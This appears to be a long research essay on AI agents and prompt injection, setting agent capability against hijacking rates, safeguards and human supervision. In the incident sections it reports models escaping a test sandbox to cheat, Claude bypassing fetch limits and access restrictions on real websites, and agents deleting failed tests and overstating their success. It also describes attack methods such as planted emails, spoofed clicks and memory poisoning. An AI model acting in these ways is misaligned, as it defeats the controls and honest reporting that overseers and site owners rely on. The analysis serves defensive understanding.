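Training a model against attacks can even create security through incompetence. Llama 3.1 8B originally completed 40 per cent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. After reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks, it completed 30 per cent, and the most successful kind of attack worked 25 per cent of the time. When He and colleagues instead trained it to copy correct actions, the most successful kind of attack worked only 15 per cent of the time, but the model also completed just 15 per cent of ordinary tasks, so some of its apparent resistance may be due to lost skill.

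PIPETTE, the researchers' own method, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to keep working on the user's task. Fixed attacks almost never succeeded against agents trained this way, and adaptive attacks succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks. Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks after this training than before, so a loss of skill does not explain why attacks on it rarely succeeded.

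### What a study must report

Readers can treat a low attack success rate as evidence of robustness only if the study also reports:

- how often the planted text reached the agent;
- how many ordinary tasks the agent completed in the same environment, and how many runs ended in invalid output or technical failure;
- the attempt rate as well as the attack success rate, with the exact rule for each;
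- whether the agent can carry out the attacker's goal when its own user asks for it;
- how many times the researchers tried each attack, and how often it worked at least once;
- whether they adapted the attacks to this agent and its defences, and how many different techniques they used.

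## Task success and hijacking rates over successive model releases

Between 2024 and 2026, AI agents went from failing most computer tasks to completing most of them. Over the same period, planted instructions came to succeed much less often in Anthropic's published tests. These results suggest that agents' resistance to attack now protects them more than their incompetence used to. But hijacking rates depend heavily on who attacked the model, how hard they tried and which safeguards were on, and a change in any of these can outweigh the progress made over several releases.

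### How much better agents have become

OSWorld tests whether an agent can do everyday tasks in desktop programs, such as editing a spreadsheet. When researchers released it in 2024, people completed about 72 per cent of the tasks and the best agent about 12 per cent. OpenAI reported 38 per cent for the model behind Operator in January 2025. In March 2026 it reported 75 per cent for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test, slightly above the human score.

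Agents improved similarly on website tasks but did not reach the human level. In WebArena's original 2023 tests, people completed 78 per cent of the tasks and the best agent completed 14 per cent. OpenAI later reported scores of 58 per cent for Operator's model and 67 per cent for GPT-5.4, again on a corrected version. The agents that Evtimov and colleagues hijacked in WASP had completed at most 21 per cent of WebArena's tasks, so their general unreliability is a poor guide to current agents.

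METR measures capability by the length of the software tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a human. Its estimate was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Agents have since taken on larger jobs. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), a tester used the model to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, a job that would have taken a team of engineers weeks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models released that November took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Companies choose such examples to impress customers, and one success doesn't show how often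 the model would succeed.

### Success on average and success every time

The scores above are averages, which can hide large variation between runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model tried 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA test and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, repeating every task five times under identical conditions.

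To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues took the share *p* of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task, calculated (2*p* − 1)² and averaged the results over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or in none, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The measure therefore gives high scores to predictable agents, including those that predictably fail.

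Accuracy rose a great deal over the 24 months, but overall reliability, which combines consistency with two other measures, improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency stayed low in every model, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can approach a task in more ways.

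Users and attackers need different things from an agent. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60 per cent of runs. The first always succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the second has an independent 60 per cent chance of succeeding on every task.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| Succeeds at least once in five tries | 60% | 99% |
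| Succeeds in all five tries | 60% | 8% |

At the same average success rate, an erratic agent is worse for a company and better for an attacker. A company that wants every refund handled correctly needs a high rate in the bottom row, while an attacker who can try five times needs only a high rate in the middle row. The slow progress on consistency therefore offers little protection to anyone relying on agents' incompetence to prevent attacks.

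Two other findings suggest the same. The agents coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random 20 per cent of the time, so a passing fault may not stop a hijacked agent either. Many were also sensitive to the wording of a request, even when its meaning stayed the same. If that applies to planted instructions, an attacker could make a failed attack succeed by rephrasing them. However, the researchers did not test attacks, and they used only two sets of tasks and one scaffold for each.

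### The falling rates on Gray Swan's benchmarks

AI companies usually publish a system card with each new model, a long document describing the model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's cards include several tests of planted instructions. The company's main outside comparison comes from benchmarks that Gray Swan builds from the most widely successful attacks in its own competitions.

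In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single strong attack on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases. The rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten tries and 63 per cent with 100. Rates for competing models reached 92 per cent. If the tries had been independent, the rate for Opus 4.5 would have been about 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. The first ten tries therefore raised the success rate almost as much as independent tries would have, but in some situations the attack failed on all 100 tries.

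Within months, Claude models resisted nearly every attack in that benchmark, and Anthropic stopped using it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) uses a replacement based on a newer competition, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) uses an enlarged version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. All the models in the table reasoned before acting, and none had safeguards designed specifically against planted instructions.

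| Benchmark version | Model | Success with 1 try | Success within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Both versions of the benchmark show a large improvement from older to newer models. But Opus 5's rate within 15 tries more than doubled when the benchmark changed, so comparing Opus 4.8's July figure with Opus 5's September figure would misleadingly suggest almost no improvement.

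The averages also combine different kinds of work. Within 15 tries, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1 per cent of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3 per cent when it wrote code, and never when it used other tools.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 at resisting planted instructions in every test. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions, and that it refused malicious requests from users least often of the models tested. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

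### What the zero in the browser tests measures

In the July card's tests of agents that browse the web, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, The Decoder reported. Professional attackers wrote the planted text, each scenario allowed ten tries, and a program checked whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Anthropic selected scenarios in which the agent always saw the text, so poor navigation could not protect it.

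The zero applies to Opus 5 with "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, switched on. Probes check incoming material for anything that looks like a planted instruction, and a separate classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, blocks suspicious tool calls. Anthropic also tested the models without either safeguard.

| Test set | Model | Successful tries, no added safeguards | Scenarios with a success | Successful tries, auto mode |
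|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, 129 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% |
| July, 129 scenarios | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% |
| July, 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 | 0% |
| July, 129 scenarios | Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 9 | 0% |
| September, 110 scenarios | Fable 5 | 6.0% | 18 | 0.09% |
| September, 110 scenarios | Fable 5.1 | 2.6% | 10 | 0% |
| September, 110 scenarios | Opus 5 | 2.1% | 7 | 0% |
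| September, 110 scenarios | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 2 | 0% |

Auto mode cut the attack success rate to zero or very close to it for every model in the table, including Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, against which about three in ten attacks succeeded without safeguards. The zero rate is therefore mostly due to the safeguards. Opus 5 itself also appears to have improved, since the rate without safeguards fell from 31.5 to 3.7 per cent.

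Even with auto mode, under which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be up to about 3 per cent of such scenarios. The figures without safeguards are also somewhat artificial, because Claude Cowork, the product tested, always runs at least the probes.

Safeguards made a large difference in 2025 too. Anthropic tested its browser agents that year with an automated attacker that had 100 tries per environment, and counted only attacks that the agent encountered. The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0 per cent for the model alone, 7.6 per cent with the original safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5 the rates were 13.8, 10.8 and 1.9 per cent. Improving the safeguards lowered the rate more than switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 did.

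The models' resistance to hijacking doesn't follow their capability. Mythos 5 was among Anthropic's most capable models in July, yet when it ran without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded against it about as often as against Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's middle tier, resisted these attacks best. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, however, Mythos 5 did better, with attackers succeeding within 15 tries 2.6 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent for Sonnet 5.

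### A stronger attacker on the same tasks

The coding tests in the September card give the most informative results for security through incompetence. They used Shade, Gray Swan's commercial automated attack tool, which learns from its successes. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 tries at each of them. The company later repeated the test with a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The models in this table reasoned before acting.

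| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

On the same 40 scenarios, the original attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in fewer than 3 per cent of its attempts and the stronger attacker in 91 per cent. Inability to carry out the attacks can therefore explain at most 9 per cent of the outcomes. As in CAISI's evaluation, the agent had mostly resisted the original attacks rather than been unable to carry them out.

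Probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 to 18 per cent, but with 200 tries the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, it failed on every try in only four scenarios.

Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker practised on the same scenarios it was later tested on. A real attacker rarely knows the details of the target's set-up, and hundreds of failed attempts may attract attention.

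Shade did much worse in the tests of agents that operate a computer. In July it succeeded in 7.1 per cent of tries against Opus 4.8 and 0.5 per cent against Opus 5. It made 200 tries against Opus 5 in each of the 14 scenarios, and all of its roughly 15 successes came in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5 per cent.

### When an older model answers

Fable 5.1's results partly reflect older models. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request that could help with hacking or biological weapons, the product passes it to an earlier model, usually Opus 4.8. Attacks on coding agents often look like hacking, so they tend to trigger this switch, and the earlier model that then reads the planted text is easier to hijack.

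Against the stronger version of Shade, about 64 per cent of Fable 5.1's requests went to Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so dividing the overall attack success rate by Opus 4.8's share gives the rate for the requests Opus 4.8 answered, about 89 per cent.

That doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune. It answered only the requests that the classifier let through, and the attacks among them may have been weaker or of a different kind. Opus 5 and Fable 5 were hijacked both directly and through the older model.

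The browser tests show the same pattern. Of 1,100 attempts to hijack Fable 5.1, 29 succeeded. Opus 4.8 had taken over in 11 per cent of the attempts, and 20 of those succeeded, or about 17 per cent. When Fable 5.1 worked alone, about 0.9 per cent succeeded. Anthropic checked all the successful attacks by hand and describes them as low in severity.

On Gray Swan's benchmark, by contrast, switching models made almost no difference. Attacks succeeded in 0.06 per cent of runs with the older model and 0.07 per cent without it. The effect of the switch evidently depends on the attacks. In the tests where it raised the success rate of attacks, a safeguard against a different danger exposed users of the newest model to some of its predecessor's vulnerability.

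### OpenAI and Google

The same Gray Swan benchmark provides the closest comparison with other companies' models. In July, attackers succeeded within 15 tries 20.8 per cent of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0 per cent against Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Anthropic reports rates of 30.4 per cent for Terra and 43.9 per cent for Luna, the other two versions. A single try succeeded against Sol 3.1 per cent of the time, which is higher than the 15-try rate for Opus 5.

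Within the GPT-5.6 family, the most capable model was the hardest to hijack. But GPT-5.6 Sol was only about as hard to hijack as GPT-5.5, so a new generation is not automatically more robust.

On the enlarged September benchmark, the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was hijacked within 15 tries in 9.2 per cent of cases. For most of the others, the rate was between 24 and 53 per cent. In July, Anthropic had warned against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the other models, because participants in the competition had attacked it directly and some of the attacks were therefore tailored to it. In September, Anthropic left out models that had been attacked in the competition.

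Anthropic competes with the other companies in its comparison and helped create the benchmark. However, one difference in the testing puts Anthropic at a disadvantage. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, but tested the Claude models without any extra safeguards against planted instructions.

The comparison also predates GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, whose rates may differ from their predecessors'. The closest independent evidence on GPT-6 is Sun and Zhang's robot test, in which GPT-6 Astra followed nearly all the planted instructions, but the test included too few of them to establish a general rate.

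Companies differ in whether they disclose how well their defences hold up against repeated attempts. Early in 2026, VentureBeat described tests of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI security. Jailbreaks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time at first and 78.5 per cent in longer conversations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no equivalent figures for persistent attacks. Promptfoo has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, and jailbreaks are a different problem from planted instructions, but a success rate for one try would be incomplete for both.

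According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Has robustness outrun capability?

Anthropic's figures support a limited version of this claim. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, released in July, capability rose substantially while attack success rates fell on every type of task that Anthropic tested. In the browser test without added safeguards, the rate fell by 88 per cent. Because the agents always saw the planted text, acceptance only had to fall enough to offset any rise in completion. If completion rose, as it probably did, acceptance fell by at least 88 per cent. On those attacks, the agents' better judgement far outweighed any protection lost as they became more competent.

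Whether it would do so on other attacks is much less certain, because most of these tests use attacks developed against older models, which gives newer models an advantage. Gray Swan trained the original coding attacker on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. Anthropic's attackers wrote the September browser attacks by testing them on Opus 4.7. Gray Swan's benchmark replays attacks from past competitions, and the September results leave out any model that those competitions targeted. Real attackers can start adapting to a new model soon after its release.

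Anthropic used to offset this with a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the newest model directly for rewards. The bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when Anthropic published the July card.

Developers may also have trained their models on attacks resembling those in the tests. Anthropic keeps its browser test environments out of training so that models cannot memorise them, but the same attack techniques could still appear elsewhere in the training data. The gap between the two versions of Shade is consistent with models having learned to resist familiar kinds of attack better than new ones, but the second attacker may simply have been more skilful.

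Gray Swan discovered that its earlier tests of Claude 5 models had allowed the model to reason in runs labelled "without thinking". As a result, the July card showed similar attack success rates for Opus 5 when it operated a computer, at 0.54 per cent with reasoning and 0.39 per cent supposedly without. In the corrected test, the rates were 0.18 per cent with reasoning and 3.57 per cent without.

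The correction adds to the mixed evidence on whether reasoning makes agents safer. Against the stronger coding attacker, reasoning cut the attack success rate for Sonnet 5 from 40 to 19 per cent, but the rate for Opus 5 was slightly higher with reasoning (91 per cent) than without (85 per cent).

Another published figure changed, though neither version was wrong. In July, Shade's original attacker succeeded in 0.56 per cent of its attempts on coding tasks against Opus 5 with reasoning. In September, the figure for the same model was 2.68 per cent, probably because the later test included the switch to Opus 4.8, which by then answered 57 per cent of the requests. The July figure measures the model, and the September figure measures something closer to the product.

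Academic tests from 2026 give a wider range of results than the system cards. When Sehwag and colleagues planted text in retrieved material, they found low hijacking rates for the most capable models, which agrees well with Anthropic's figures. But most of those models were hijacked more often when the text arrived in a reply to a question they had asked. Wu and colleagues' disguised emails and Liao and colleagues' desktop attacks succeeded far more often.

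These researchers have no model to sell, but they have a reason to look for attacks that work, since a failed attack makes a less interesting paper. Much of the remaining data comes from Gray Swan and Promptfoo, which earn money from finding weaknesses, and Anthropic, which earns money from showing that it has fixed them. The results can still be reconciled. Attacks rarely succeed against current models from the leading companies when they are of a familiar kind and appear in a familiar place, but they succeed much more often when they are new, well disguised or tailored to the model.

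The system cards also measure the chance that a single attack succeeds, but the danger to a user depends as well on how many attacks the agent meets. An agent that spends a day on a large project reads far more outside material than one that summarises ten emails. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, the success rate of a single attack attempt fell from 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 0.2 per cent for Opus 5. If users gave Opus 5 work that exposed it to two and a half times as many attacks, it would be hijacked about as often as Opus 4.8 was.

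At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1 per cent for a single try, a malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes would still hijack one assistant on average. That is far fewer than the 47 implied by Opus 4.5's rate on the older benchmark, though the attacks were different. But a hijacked assistant can now do much more, and the harm depends on what its user has allowed it to read, send and delete.

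## Incidents and human supervision in real use

In real use, the harm a hijacked agent does also depends on whether anyone is watching it. News reports about attacks on agents often mix three kinds of event: demonstrations in which researchers hijack a product, flaws that researchers find and the company fixes before any known abuse, and attacks in which people lose money or data.

Only the last kind is direct evidence of harm, but all three can help show whether agents' incompetence used to protect people. If an older, less competent agent could have carried out the same attack, improvements in agents did not make it possible.

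### EchoLeak and the one-step theft

In June 2025, Aim Security published details of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats. An attacker could send an employee an email containing planted instructions, which the employee didn't have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions, putting private information into a web address in its answer. The employee's software would then contact that address automatically, sending the information to the attacker.

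Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw as critical, fixed it on its own servers before any known abuse, and said that no customers had been affected.

The theft required very little skill from Copilot, which only had to pick out something sensitive from the material in its context and write one link. It didn't have to navigate menus or remember a plan from one page to the next. Researchers had already made chatbots leak information through web addresses in 2023, so a much weaker model could have done the same.

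Unlike a chatbot in 2023, which usually had little to leak except the conversation itself, Copilot could read a company's mail. Microsoft had defended it with a filter for planted instructions and a restriction on outside addresses, rather than relying on its unreliability. The researchers found ways around both defenses.

### The July 2026 demonstrations

Four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. Constantin (2026) argues in *AI agent security* that the attacks have a common cause: a model's mistakes become exploitable once people give it access to their email and calendar, a memory and the power to act.

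A team at Manifold Security attacked Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model operate a user's browser. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. It did not check whether the click was real, so another extension in the same browser could fake one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

The model had no suspicious text to recognise, because the request looked like one of its normal tasks. Training it to ignore planted instructions would not have helped. The agent was almost certain to accept the request, and the result depended mainly on whether it could do the work. An agent as clumsy as those in WASP might well have failed to navigate the mailbox, so incompetence could have offered some protection against this attack, though not against EchoLeak. However, developers build such tasks into a product because the agent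 is good at them.

Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical if the user had turned on the "Act without asking" mode. In that mode, Claude reads the material without the user noticing.

Another of the July attacks involved an agent's memory, the notes that some agents keep from one session to the next. An attacker who gets something into those notes can influence the agent long after it has left the web page or email where the attack began. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) cites two earlier experiments of this type. In one, planted material entered the memory in 95 per cent of cases and later affected the agent's actions in 70 per cent. In the other, the figures were 98 and 60 per cent.

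An agent that keeps no notes is immune to this, much as GPT-4o's lack of memory protected it from some attacks in WASP. Developers add memory because users want agents that remember their preferences and unfinished work, but this improvement also gives attackers a new place to plant text.

These demonstrations show only that the attacks are possible. The researcher has usually chosen the product, prepared the conditions and tried several times, and the result doesn't show how many users criminals have attacked in the same way.

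### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, suggested that an attacker had used an engineer's compromised laptop to submit withdrawals. By then, Binance and its partners had frozen about $3 billion of the stolen funds. Four days later, Binance said in a longer account that one of its own AI tools had also played a part.

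According to Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, the attack took place over several months:

- In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
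- In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a test assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malicious software that the computer's security tools missed.
- On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it they compromised the computers of the first engineer and a third.
- On 29 October, they logged on to the third engineer's computer and used credentials stolen from the first to run their own program inside Binance's systems. Binance's wallets then sent out the money in about four minutes.

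Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames the theft on "vibe coding", or having an AI write software from a description in ordinary language. The engineer who clicked on the advertisement in June was trying to install an AI coding tool. But the click explains only how the attackers learned whom to target. Binance removed that infection months before the theft, and people have long clicked on malicious advertisements for other kinds of software.

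The step on 20 October is more relevant but hard to interpret, because Muncaster doesn't say what the AI tool could do or how the attackers controlled it. They may have planted instructions for a model to read, as in a typical hijacking. They may equally have given it direct orders from the engineer's computer, in which case the tool could reasonably have treated them as an employee. Or they may have exploited a flaw in the software around the model.

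If the tool had to plan and carry out an intrusion into two computers, an agent from 2024 would probably have failed, and greater capability helped the thieves. If it only passed a file or a command to machines it was already connected to, an ordinary administration program could have done the same. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, so the company evidently thought access was at least part of the problem.

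Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. The other steps were a tampered programming tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Security experts have asked for years what hackers can do with AI, but seldom what they can do with the AI tools inside the companies they attack. Segal called this the first large incident in the public record to raise the second question.

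The attackers may still have used AI for the other steps. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive their targets. This doesn't contradict Segal, who says these steps did not need AI, and fake recruiters fooled engineers long before language models could write convincing messages.

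The theft shows that an attacker already inside a company may find its AI tools useful, but it is weak evidence that such tools have become easier to hijack. The size of the loss is also a poor measure of how capable the tool was, since it depended on how much money the wallets held and what the stolen credentials allowed.

### When the attacker's own agent makes things up

An agent's incompetence can also protect victims when attackers are the ones running it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations. The agent did most of the work, and the attackers broke into a few of the targets. But the agent often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic described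 as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Accounts from 2026 suggest that the obstacle has become smaller. Siddik describes a July test of hacking ability at OpenAI in which models escaped the test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the two companies, the models were looking for secret information to help them cheat in the test. The models collected credentials, moved between systems and took thousands of actions. An agent that kept acting on invented passwords would be unlikely to get so far.

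There was no spy in this case, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in its products to measure the models' full ability. Siddik treats the details as preliminary because they come from the organisations involved. The case doesn't show how many of the thousands of actions were mistakes. An agent that tries a password finds out at once whether it works, so it can recover from making one up, even if the same made-up password would mislead a person reading its report.

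The agents were still far from reliable at such work. ExploitGym tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Claude Mythos Preview had the best result on this test in Siddik's review, succeeding in 157 out of 898, or 17 per cent. Newer models may do better.

Agents doing legitimate work also still misreport their results. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In about 2 per cent, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. This rate can't be compared directly with the espionage campaign, because Anthropic gave no figure for it.

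### Obstacles that no longer stop the agent

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes another way greater capability can remove accidental protection. It lists things that Claude did on real websites without any attacker telling it to. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. It also got around restrictions to reach data that required a payment or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

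Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic informed the agencies and the White House. It says the known cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than incidents it had reported in July and September.

The link-shortening case is the most useful for understanding security through incompetence. A less resourceful agent would have given up when it reached the fetch tool's limit. The restriction would then have appeared to work to the developer, but only because the agent hadn't thought of another route. A weak agent can therefore make poor safeguards look effective, just as it can make itself look robust.

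An agent that works around restrictions to finish its user's task may do the same for an attacker's task after a hijacking. This is an inference, because none of the October cases involved a hijacking. An attacker who planted a simple goal might now benefit from the agent's persistence. That was unlikely in 2024, when a restriction usually ended the attempt.

Not every case required a new ability. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in 2025, sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields blank. Many earlier agents could have filled in the same web form, so it was the model's poor judgement that caused the problem.

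An agent can also do harm because it mistakes a real environment for a simulation. Siddik describes three incidents at Anthropic in which models took part in a hacking exercise run by another company. The models were told the exercise was an offline simulation, but the environment was connected to the internet, and the models got into real organisations' systems. If the models had been less skilled at hacking, the mistake in the set-up might have gone unnoticed.

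Anthropic responded to the October cases by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

### Why incidents are hard to count

Nobody can calculate an attack success rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many attacks failed. An assistant that ignores a planted instruction may leave no record, and a company that finds a failed attack has little reason to announce it. Binance, unusually, reported stopping 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, but that count includes only the attacks it noticed, and Muncaster doesn't report how many involved an AI tool.

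The published cases are also a selected sample, because researchers publish attacks that worked and companies decide what to disclose. Anthropic, for example, withheld some details of the October cases to protect the affected organisations. Siddik notes that neither the OpenAI incident nor Anthropic's three hacking incidents can show how often such incidents happen.

Greater capability may also make successful attacks harder to notice. A clumsy hijacked agent may abandon the user's task, open irrelevant pages or stop with an error, which might make the user look more closely. If hijacked agents in real use also finish the user's task, as they did in RedTeamCUA's full-length tests, lists of incidents are most likely to miss the hijackings that agents carry out competently.

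A rise in reported incidents would also be hard to explain. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026. Even if each agent were as easy to hijack as before, twice as many agents would lead to about twice as many incidents. Over the same period, models also improved, products gained new tools and memory, attackers became more experienced, and people learned to trust agents with more work.

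### How much people let agents do unsupervised

A person can stop an attack even after the model has accepted the attacker's instructions. If people check agents' work less as the agents improve, they weaken this safeguard just as the agents become less likely to make mistakes that would cause an attack to fail.

The most detailed data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic studied people's use of Claude Code and about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose full auto-approve, which lets it work without asking.

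People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the work that Claude Code does between receiving a message and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

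Interrupting an agent after it makes a mistake may be sensible for ordinary programming, because the user can usually restore the old version of a wrongly edited file. But stopping the agent a minute after a password is stolen doesn't get the password back. Approval before an action therefore protects better against an attacker than interruption afterwards.

Users' reasons for interrupting Claude Code also suggest that few of them were watching for attacks. The most common reason was to provide missing technical information or correct a mistake (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). None of the five most common reasons concerned security. These users would have little reason to interrupt an agent that quickly completed an attacker's task and then returned to its work. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so they also had little time to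 notice anything wrong.

With agents built by other companies, people were less involved in more complex tasks. There were signs of human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users.

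Overall, 73 per cent of these actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. These figures are reassuring about the average action, but an attacker needs only one. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and sending an email is also the step that matters to the stranger who wants the user's calendar. Claude classified the actions and had no information about safeguards outside the material it examined. Some people may also have reviewed an agent's work later without the data recording it.

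### Experience or capability?

Anthropic compared auto-approval among people with different amounts of experience, not among people using different models, so the increase doesn't show that people trust better models more, though it is often read that way. Someone may turn off approval requests after 200 sessions because the model has improved, because they have learned which tasks are safe to hand over, or because they have found the setting.

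The people at the two ends of the scale also differ. Anthropic published the comparison on 18 February 2026, and it covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. These heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent work alone from the start, so the rise from 20 to over 40 per cent may partly reflect which users stayed.

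Anthropic has better evidence on how long the agent works without stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, whereas Anthropic argues that better models alone would have caused a jump after each release. It concludes that people were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, and that models could already handle more independence than users allowed them.

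The smooth curve does not rule out an effect of capability, because people may need weeks to discover that they can trust a new model more, which would spread the effect of each release over time. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled within about a month. The models hadn't become worse, so a change in who uses an agent can evidently alter the length of these turns.

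At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people supervising a more capable agent less. But the employees had also gained four months of experience, and the product had improved in other ways. They may also have intervened less because there was less to correct, while paying just as much attention.

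A better test would compare people with the same amount of experience, doing similar work, just before and just after a new model appeared. If auto-approval rose immediately among all of them, capability would be the likely cause. Until someone does this, the evidence suggests that people check individual actions less as they get used to agents. It is plausible but unproved that they do so because agents have become more capable.

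Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, and the reason makes little difference to an attacker. The agents they use now seldom fail to finish a task. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so many people will gain that experience quickly.

### What approval is worth

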